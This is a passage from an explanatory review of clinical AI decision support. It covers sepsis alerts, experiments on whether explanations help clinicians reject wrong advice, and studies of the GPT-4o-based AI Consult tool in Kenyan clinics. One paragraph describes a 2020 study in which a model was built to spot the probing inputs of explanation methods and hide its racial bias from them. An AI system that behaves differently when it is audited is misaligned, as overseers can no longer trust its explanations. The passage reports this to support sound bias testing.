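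The alternative is to keep the alert on but withhold it from a random sample of patients, so that the hospital can still measure the untreated risk. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes retraining models on such a sample. The hospital has to choose these patients deliberately. It can't rely on patients whose doctors saw the score and did nothing, since those doctors may have had good reasons not to treat them.

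The harm from withholding an alert depends on how well the alert works. In the example with a 40% untreated risk, estimating that risk to within 5 percentage points would require withholding the alert from about 370 patients who would have triggered it. If the alert halves the risk, about 74 of them would deteriorate because it was withheld. Estimating the risk only to within 10 points would reduce this to about 90 patients and 18 avoidable deteriorations.

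Randomly withholding an alert is easier to defend before anyone knows whether it helps, because the alert might also do harm. *Transforming sepsis management* warns that randomizing patients this way still complicates informed consent. Ansari and colleagues add that withholding becomes harder to justify once clinicians rely on the alert and it is part of standard care. Random withholding is therefore better suited to the first months of use than to permanent monitoring.

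### Estimating the untreated outcome

Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the figures instead of withholding alerts. Their formula for positive predictive value (PPV) is

corrected PPV = observed PPV − (change in the event rate caused by the alert / share of patients flagged)

In the earlier example, the alert led doctors to treat an extra 10% of all patients, and treatment lowered each one's risk by 20 percentage points. The alert therefore changed the overall event rate by −2 points, which gives

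0.20 − (−0.02 / 0.10) = 0.40

This gives the right answer only because the example states the effect of treatment. If analysts thought treatment lowered risk by 10 points, they would get 0.30. They could easily make that mistake because, as with off-policy evaluation, the records may omit whatever made doctors treat some patients and not others. No test of the data can rule out such unrecorded differences.

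The method worked well in simulations, but it has other limits. It assumes that the model influences clinicians only through its alerts, and it handles a single prediction per patient, whereas sepsis models recalculate their scores several times an hour. Simply adding treatment to the model as another input does not solve the problem, and Ansari and colleagues warn that it can make the error worse, because sicker patients get more treatment and the model may then associate treatment with higher risk.

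Developers can also design a model from the start to predict risk with and without treatment. For example, it might estimate a patient's risk if she receives antibiotics now and her risk if she receives none in the next six hours. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. A doctor would learn more from it than from an ordinary risk score, but it ideally requires data from randomized trials. With ordinary records, it depends on the same kind of assumptions about unrecorded differences.

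### What would settle a dispute

Chart review by clinicians is the best way to settle disputes about whether patients had the condition. Reviewers can recognize that a patient had sepsis even though nobody billed for it, or that her organs were failing for another reason. They can also judge when a careful doctor would first have suspected sepsis. Reviewers should not see the model's scores. For questions of timing, they should read the record only up to the moment they are judging, because knowing that a patient died makes early signs look more obvious.

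Chart review takes too long to cover every patient. Dutta and colleagues checked 35 randomly selected records to confirm that their software was applying the sepsis definitions correctly to 198,494 encounters. Reviewing a larger sample could test the definitions themselves. But a reviewer cannot tell from a chart whether a patient who received antibiotics and recovered would have deteriorated without them.

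A silent trial with a chart-reviewed label should settle whether the alert predicts anything clinicians don't already suspect, provided analysts exclude scores that come after the first sign of suspicion. Only a randomized comparison can convincingly show whether using the alert helps patients, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomized trial.

Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about how to define sepsis, and chart review could have tested their definitions. But only a trial that randomly showed or withheld alerts could have established whether the alerts helped patients. If the trial had compared deaths among all patients whose scores crossed the alert threshold, the result would not have depended on whose definition was right.

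## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong alerts?

An alert that improves outcomes in a trial will still sometimes be wrong, and an explanation is supposed to help clinicians notice when it is. The explanation can do this only if it accurately reflects what drove the model's output and clinicians have time to use it. A nurse with two minutes cannot use a complete account of a 66-input model, even if that account is accurate. A short list of plausible reasons is easy to use but may have little to do with how the model reached its score.

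### Are the explanations faithful?

Doctors can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by whether it looks right. Suppose software detects pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and the heat map highlights a metal marker beside the patient's shoulder. If the model relied on the marker, the map is faithful and shows a flaw in the model. A map that highlighted the lung would look better to a doctor but would misrepresent what the model relied on.

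Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more direct test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced an image model's learned weights with random numbers, then drew the heat maps again. A faithful map should change a great deal, because what the model learned is gone. Some methods passed, but others, such as guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps even after the researchers had randomized much of the network. These methods seem mostly to trace edges in the picture, which can look convincing whatever the model is doing.

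Nishanth Arun and colleagues ran similar tests on chest X-rays in 2021. They also checked whether the maps stayed the same after the model was retrained and whether the maps covered the abnormality. Each of the eight methods failed at least one test. A map that misses the abnormality may still be faithful, because the model may have used something else in the X-ray.

Another problem with feature attributions is that two methods can disagree about the same prediction without either making a mistake. For example, a model might start from a baseline risk of 5%, add 20 percentage points if high creatinine, low urine output or both suggest that the kidneys are failing, and add 5 points for a fever. A patient with all three signs has a risk of 30%. One method removes each input in turn and records how far the risk falls. Removing creatinine changes nothing, because the low urine output still adds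 the 20 points. Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every order of adding the inputs, split the 20 points evenly between creatinine and urine output.

| Input | Removing one input at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| High creatinine | 0 | 10 |
| Low urine output | 0 | 10 |
| Fever | 5 | 5 |

The first column gives fever as the only reason for the alert, while the second ranks it as the least important reason. A doctor who suspects a mistyped creatinine needs the first column, which correctly shows that fixing the value would not change the score. To find out what the model has detected, a doctor needs the second column, because the first leaves out the kidneys. A one-line explanation is unlikely to include the method that produced it.

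Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Most had seen explanation methods disagree with each other, and they tended to resolve the disagreements with rules of thumb.

Attributions can also hide a bias. Many attribution methods work by running the model on made-up inputs and recording its outputs. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program that decided real cases by race but detected made-up inputs and used harmless features for those, so the explanations listed the harmless features. A vendor would have to do this on purpose, but a hospital that wants to know whether an alert is biased should test its results in different groups of patients rather than rely on attributions.

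### The JAMA experiment

Before their selective-prediction experiment, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model (JAMA, 2023). In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read real cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were.

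The clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI, with an average accuracy of 73%. They then diagnosed three cases with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

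| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heat maps should have made the bias visible, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age.

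Clinicians who saw the biased model's heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who saw only its predictions, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes a recovery of nearly two-thirds of the loss caused by the biased predictions, so the experiment does not prove that heat maps are useless. But clinicians who saw them still did much worse than without AI. With the standard model, the heat maps' apparent benefit of 1.5 points could also easily be due to chance.

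To use such a map, a clinician has to understand that the model based its prediction on the highlighted area, notice that the area is bone, and conclude that she should ignore the prediction. She still has to make the diagnosis herself, so even a perfect warning would probably only bring her accuracy back to about 73%.

Heat maps did little to help specialists either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

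### How strongly wrong advice influences doctors

Other experiments show how strongly AI suggestions influence clinicians, and an explanation would have to overcome that influence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

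| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Some of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping readers, so wrong ones may have lowered the inexperienced readers' accuracy by less than 60 points. Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

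Experience was a better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as clear without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear both times. Because the AI had annotated the images, anyone who could recognize a harmless variation could easily check the annotations. But there were only about three readers at each level of experience, so one unusually careful person could have changed the result.

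Doctors are not especially deferential to AI. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Do as AI say*, 2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the same advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy in either group of doctors. Doctors' ratings of an AI's advice are therefore a poor guide to whether they will follow it.

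Gaube and colleagues also looked for doctors who were consistently easy or hard to mislead. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% rejected the wrong advice both times. This is weak evidence for two kinds of doctor, because each doctor received only two pieces of wrong advice. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being misled each time, about 25% would have been misled twice and 25% not at all. A hospital would need many more cases per doctor to find out who needs extra training.

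### Advice on treating sepsis

Sepsis software mostly uses measurements from the patient's record, so its explanations are usually lists of inputs. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients described on a screen. In some cases the doctors saw an AI's recommended doses, and in others they also saw which inputs had most influenced the recommendation.

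The recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, compared with 85 when it came with an explanation. Doctors spent 79 seconds per case without the explanation and 83 with it, so they probably did not study the explanations for long. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not predict whether they followed the advice. The experiment did not use deliberately wrong advice, so it shows only that the explanations did not change how much doctors relied on the AI.

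Several doctors said the listed inputs made no physiological sense. This is a problem for explanations in general, since a model may be useful because it finds patterns that doctors don't know about, and a faithful explanation of such a pattern will probably look wrong to them.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a mock intensive care unit with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients, and for two of them the AI recommended an extreme overdose or underdose. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if requests for a senior opinion also count as catching the error.

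These results are better than those in radiology, but the task was easier in some ways. The errors were extreme, and the doctors had already chosen their own doses, knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, and were under no time pressure. The nurse then tried to talk each doctor into accepting one unsafe recommendation, and succeeded with two junior doctors.

Stopping 29% of safe recommendations would be a serious problem in practice. If one recommendation in ten were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would stop about 8 unsafe and 26 safe recommendations in every 100, so about three-quarters of the recommendations they stopped would be safe.

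All the doctors saw the same four types of explanation with each recommendation, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 19 of the doctors and reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* that they looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real. The doctors probably recognized most of the dangerous doses by comparing them with their own.

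*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) varied the form of the advice. The study gave 228 critical-care physicians difficult cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. A panel of five experts had judged which treatments were best. Each physician saw one type of advice from a real model and handled one case without advice. The model did well on sepsis patients overall but poorly on these cases.

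| Advice shown | Physicians' choices that were among the best | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56% | 32% |
| Two or three options to consider | 48% | 31% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43% | 43% |

No type of advice was significantly better than no advice, although a single recommendation was significantly better than a list of options to avoid. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a treatment close to it, for instance by accepting the fluid dose and changing the vasopressor. These compromises were among the best treatments much more often than choices further from the advice were.

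The experiment suggests that giving doctors more information may not make them more critical, though it did not test explanations themselves. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to encourage independent thinking. But physicians who saw several options relied on good and poor ones about equally, and some found conflicting options frustrating. A few who saw a single recommendation wrote that it made them think harder about the patient.

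### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map and may also be more persuasive. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

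Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20), averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could ignore the recommendations.

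Unlike that trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared different explanations. The researchers randomized 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The errors in the output were GPT-4's own rather than planted by the researchers.

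Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12 points over those with no help and 7 points over those who saw a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being better able to judge whether the model was right. Their figures on how often radiologists adopted the model's diagnosis support only half of that explanation:

| GPT-4's output | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
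|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation both right | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81% | 75% | 94% |
| Diagnosis and explanation both wrong | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more willing to accept a correct diagnosis, even when the reasoning was wrong. It did not make them noticeably better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis than when they had no real explanation. With ranked lists, radiologists adopted a wrong first entry 80% of the time, compared with 30% for wrong diagnoses given with step-by-step reasoning. The 30% figure comes from only four cases, so it could change with a different set of cases.

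The comparison is also slightly unfair, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

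### When an explanation only persuades

An explanation that makes clinicians accept all advice more readily will look helpful in an experiment where the advice is always right. Two of the most favourable studies used only correct advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians who were not radiologists benefited considerably when the AI's advice came with marks on the image. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance.

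Hur and colleagues (2025) showed doctors an AI's advice about blood for surgery. Doctors moved further towards the advice when it came with feature attributions (Shapley values) than when it came alone, and further still when the researchers added an explanation in clinical language. This suggests that clinical language is more convincing than feature attributions, but the study does not show that it makes doctors better at telling right advice from wrong.

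Whether persuasion helps depends on how often the software is right. If p is the share of alerts that are right, and an explanation raises acceptance of right alerts by a and of wrong alerts by b, then

change in correct responses = p × a − (1 − p) × b

A result from an accurate diagnostic tool may not apply to a sepsis alert. For example, if an explanation raises acceptance of all alerts by 10 percentage points, clinicians make 8 more correct responses per 100 alerts when 90% of alerts are right, but about 8 fewer when 12% are right, as in the Michigan test of the original Epic model. This calculation treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, although they aren't.

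### The defenders' reply

These experiments may understate how much explanations can help. The most discouraging results come from heat maps, which show which part of an image influenced the model's output but not what the model detected there. Participants also usually met the software for the first time in the experiment, with brief instructions. A nurse who sees the same kind of explanation every day for a year might learn what it looks like when the model is wrong. The Pakistani trial is limited evidence against this, because its training covered language models in general, not the typical faults of one tool.

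The best argument for explanations is that they help when they make a wrong answer easy to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to software more as its output became harder to verify. Outside medicine, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced people's over-reliance on an AI that helped them solve mazes, when the explanations made it much easier to check the AI's route.

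A list of inputs can sometimes make this easy to check. The nurse whose patient has a recorded lactate of 18 can look up the laboratory report without understanding how the model works. None of the wrong-advice experiments above tested explanations that let the clinician trace an error to one wrong value and check it. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* offers some indirect support, since clinicians treating sepsis updated their assessments when the software flagged a patient's unusual features.

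The argument that explanations help clinicians reject wrong alerts is plausible when the input data are bad, but the most important experiments haven't tested it. It is less plausible for false alarms in which every input value is correct, because checking the values would reveal no error.

### From written cases to the ward

Most of these experiments used written cases, which could exaggerate the influence of wrong advice. Participants may take less care because no patient can be harmed. They also can't examine the patient or ask a colleague. The physicians in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues took a median of 106 seconds per case, while those in the eye-tracking study, who had a mannequin and a paper chart, took more than five minutes.

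Vignettes could also understate the problem. Researchers select the relevant facts and present them without interruptions, and participants know someone is studying their decisions. Errors are also often common in these studies. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main set of mammograms and half of the flawed ChatGPT recommendations, which should have made participants suspicious. On a ward with a very accurate tool, months might pass between errors.

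Clinicians who know that nearly nine in ten sepsis alerts are false may be more inclined to dismiss an alert than to follow it. The clinicians in the experiments above, by contrast, expected advice on a case they were already considering, and had not received many unrequested messages that day. The experiments are good evidence that clinicians who trust a tool will often follow its wrong advice, and that the explanations tested so far do not reliably prevent this. They don't show how many wrong sepsis alerts a nurse will act on, or whether an explanation would make her read an alert she would otherwise dismiss.

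### A field trial of explanations

A hospital that already uses an alert could test whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong alerts. Every ward would keep the alert, and a random half of the wards would also see one line with the main reasons for it. Withholding the reasons is easier to justify than withholding the alert, because most hospitals have no good evidence that the reasons help. Creating wrong alerts for real patients would be unethical, but the researchers would not need to, because the software already produces many.

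The trial should measure responses to false alarms and true alerts separately. For example, chart reviewers who don't know which wards had explanations could identify the patients with sepsis. The researchers would then count unnecessary antibiotics after false alarms and late antibiotics after true alerts. If unnecessary treatment fell without a rise in late treatment, the explanations would be helping clinicians distinguish false alarms from true alerts. If late treatment also rose, the explanations would only have made clinicians more sceptical of alerts in general.

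The length of the trial depends on how long it takes to collect enough true alerts. Suppose clinicians give unnecessary antibiotics after 30% of false alarms, and explanations reduce this to 25%. Detecting the change with 80% power would take about 2,500 false alarms if the researchers randomized individual patients. Michigan's hospital had that many in less than six months. In the Michigan test, 78% of patients with true alerts got antibiotics on time. Detecting a fall to 73% would take about 2,300 true alerts, or roughly two and a half years at the same hospital. Randomizing wards would require more alerts of both kinds, so several hospitals would have to take part. A shorter trial could show that explanations reduce overtreatment but might miss the harm to patients with sepsis.

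The trial still wouldn't show whether clinicians had used the explanation's content or just paused because there was more to read. Simulations could test this more safely. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers shuffled the reasons attached to an AI's insulin doses and showed them to doctors without disclosing the shuffling. If doctors respond to shuffled reasons as they do to real ones, they aren't using the explanation's content.

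## Confabulated advice from language-model alerts

When a language model writes an alert, it can confabulate the advice or the reasons for it. Much of the evidence from live care comes from AI Consult, a tool that clinics in Kenya use. Doctors have reviewed its logged recommendations, and a randomized trial has tested whether it helps patients.

The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private network of 16 sites in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

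### Green, yellow and red

In the first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, an officer pressed a button to ask for advice, so the output was not an alert. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025 and which runs in the background. Whenever an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends everything written so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, the reason for it and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.

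| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A check mark |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the officer can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer is free to change nothing.

AI Consult's developers set its alert threshold in words, by giving the model definitions and examples of each colour, rather than as a number like the 6 that Michigan used for its sepsis score. In testing, red alerts fired too often because officers had left out parts of the patient's history, so the developers made the instructions more lenient. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that early in live use the tool also flagged missing blood pressures in children, which Penda does not routinely measure. Those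 alerts were useless but not confabulated, because the blood pressures really were missing.

### The 2024 records

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. In all of these visits, officers had used the button version and chosen its most detailed type of response. The panel found confabulations in 50 responses, or 3.4% (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 4.5%).

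| Kind of error | Responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread drug name or abbreviation | 14 | "FGC", meaning fair general condition, became "female genital circumcision" |
| Conflict with the record | 8 | The response ruled out signs of dehydration, but the note did not mention hydration |
| Misjudged measurement | 8 | The response called an oxygen saturation of 95% abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level |
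| Not clear from the reviewer's comments | 20 | |

The researchers counted any clinically inaccurate information as a hallucination, not just invented facts. The last example in the table is a misinterpretation, since the 95% was in the record.

A rate like 3.4% also depends on what counts as one output. Elham Asgari and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 1.5% of the sentences in notes that language models wrote from consultations contained a hallucination. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one.

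Harmful advice was more common than confabulation. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%) and rated the safety concern as major in 37 and minor in 78. Follow-up found no patients injured by the advice.

Penda's own quality team had previously audited 100 outputs of the same version and found none unsafe, though one case had too little documentation to assess. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none among the other 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards, unless the tool got much worse within a few months. A vendor's or hospital's claim that an audit found no harmful advice therefore means little without the auditors' criteria.

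The later review has its own weaknesses. One reviewer gave 10 of the 37 major ratings, and when the researchers rechecked the major cases, many turned out to be judgement calls. Penda staff co-wrote the study, and Penda's human resources department recruited the reviewers.

### Harm without confabulation

At least 65 of the 115 harmful responses contained no confabulations, because only 50 responses contained any. The most common problems were unsuitable medication (54 cases) and failure to mention a serious possible diagnosis (37 cases).

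A response can be harmful even if every sentence in it is true. For example, if a woman of 28 has pain in the lower right of her abdomen, the software might correctly list the signs of appendicitis and recommend a scan, but leave out a pregnancy test. The officer may then miss an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. The reviewers criticized one response for this omission in a similar patient. Some confabulations are harmless because they are absurd, such as the reading of "FGC" in the table, which would mislead few officers.

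A hospital that measures only confabulation will therefore miss much of the harm. Measuring guideline compliance instead would help little, since the reviewers judged that 99% of the responses fully or mostly followed local guidelines.

In 917 of the 1,469 visits (62%), officers changed nothing in the record after reading the advice. In 362 of these, they kept to a potentially harmful plan although the advice would have helped. They fully adopted 25 of the 115 harmful recommendations and partly adopted another 42, or 58% in total. By contrast, Agweyu and colleagues say officers acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time.

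The gap between 22% and 58% is probably less alarming than it looks. The 22% seems to be the 118 visits in which the advice reduced a risk, divided by the 547 in which the officer's first notes raised a safety concern. In some of those 547 visits, the officer may not have received helpful advice. Dividing instead by the 480 visits in which helpful advice either reduced the risk or went unheeded gives 25%, which is still far below 58%.

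However, most of the harmful responses rated major were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer counts as adopting such advice if she keeps her plan, but she has to change her plan to benefit from a correction. If many of the minor cases were similar, officers may have been reluctant to change their plans rather than especially inclined to follow bad advice. The tool still failed those patients, because an officer who asks for a second opinion and gets agreement has less reason to reconsider her plan.

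### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the background version to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of them. The main comparison began in March, after a month in which Penda adjusted the alerts and officers got used to them.

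Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Penda would need to use the tool in about 18 visits to prevent one diagnostic error and in about 14 to prevent one treatment error. These results imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57% without it.

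The study used a strict measure, by which more than half of ordinary visits contained treatment errors. *Editor's Pick*, a UCSF commentary on the study, warns that the unusually high baseline and the non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement scores between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

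More seriously, the raters saw only the written record. Suppose two officers each give a child with a cough the same care. One gets an alert about missing follow-up instructions and writes down advice she would otherwise only have said aloud. Her record looks better, although the children's treatment is the same.

Patients' own reports were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients whose officers had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. Chance could explain this difference, and only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call.

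The study also shows how often the colours were misleading. The software ran silently for officers without the tool, so the researchers could compare its final colour with the physicians' ratings in both groups.

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours were related to the error rate for diagnosis and treatment, but not for the choice of tests. Even so, the raters found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the software flagged no concerns about treatment. The green check mark may make these misses worse than ordinary ones, because an officer could easily take it as approval of her plan. Penda added the mark so that officers would not wait for a possible alert.

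OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Of the 18 authors, 10 worked for Penda and 7 for OpenAI. The model was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### The randomized trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the tool helped patients. The team, which shared three Penda authors with the 2025 study, randomized 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool decided which cases counted as failures.

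Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The crude odds ratio was 1.08, meaning slightly higher odds of failure with the tool. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, it was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), meaning lower odds with the tool.

The likely cause of the reversal is that the two groups attended different clinics. The researchers randomized officers, not patients, so chance and staffing could leave a clinic with many more patients in one group. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman for other reasons, the tool's group will look worse overall. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

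| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk clinic | 20 of 400 (5%) | 44 of 1,100 (4%) |
| Low-risk clinic | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,500 (2.1%) | 47 of 1,500 (3.1%) |

The tool reduces failures at each clinic, but the combined figures show an increase because most of its patients attend the high-risk clinic. The adjusted analysis avoids this misleading result by comparing patients within clinics. It also limits the influence of any single officer who saw many patients and had unusually many failures.

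The adjusted result is therefore the better estimate, but it does not show that the tool works. It corresponds to about 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Too few patients were hospitalized or died (14 with the tool, 17 without) to draw conclusions about severe harm.

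Officers in the comparison group may also have already learned from the tool. During the rollout, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had the tool, apparently because they learned to avoid common mistakes. The trial began in the same network four days after that study ended. Any officers who lost access to the tool could have kept their new habits, which would make the tool look less useful.

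As in the 2025 study, reviewers rated the records of officers with the tool more highly. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Yet the trial found no improvement in antibiotic use for fever, in malaria prescriptions, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but one would expect this pattern if the tool improved notes more than care. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts the better ratings in its headline, though treatment failure was the outcome the trial was designed to test.

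The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and its sponsor was PATH, a global health organization that employs the paper's corresponding author. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The paper identifies the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Enrolment began in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the date is wrong. This kind of ambiguity is one reason a log should record the model version with every recommendation.

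### Who followed the unsafe red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. The table combines these ratings with what the officers did, using counts from a flow diagram that Agweyu and colleagues published with the trial.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
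|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or mostly safe | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe to some degree | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 195 (19.5%) | 573 (57%) | 232 (23%) |

Officers fully followed 21% of the unsafe alerts and at least partly followed 60%. When they partly followed an alert, they may have acted only on its safe parts, so they acted on the unsafe advice in between 21% and 60% of these alerts. There were only 42 unsafe alerts, so the true percentages could be quite different.

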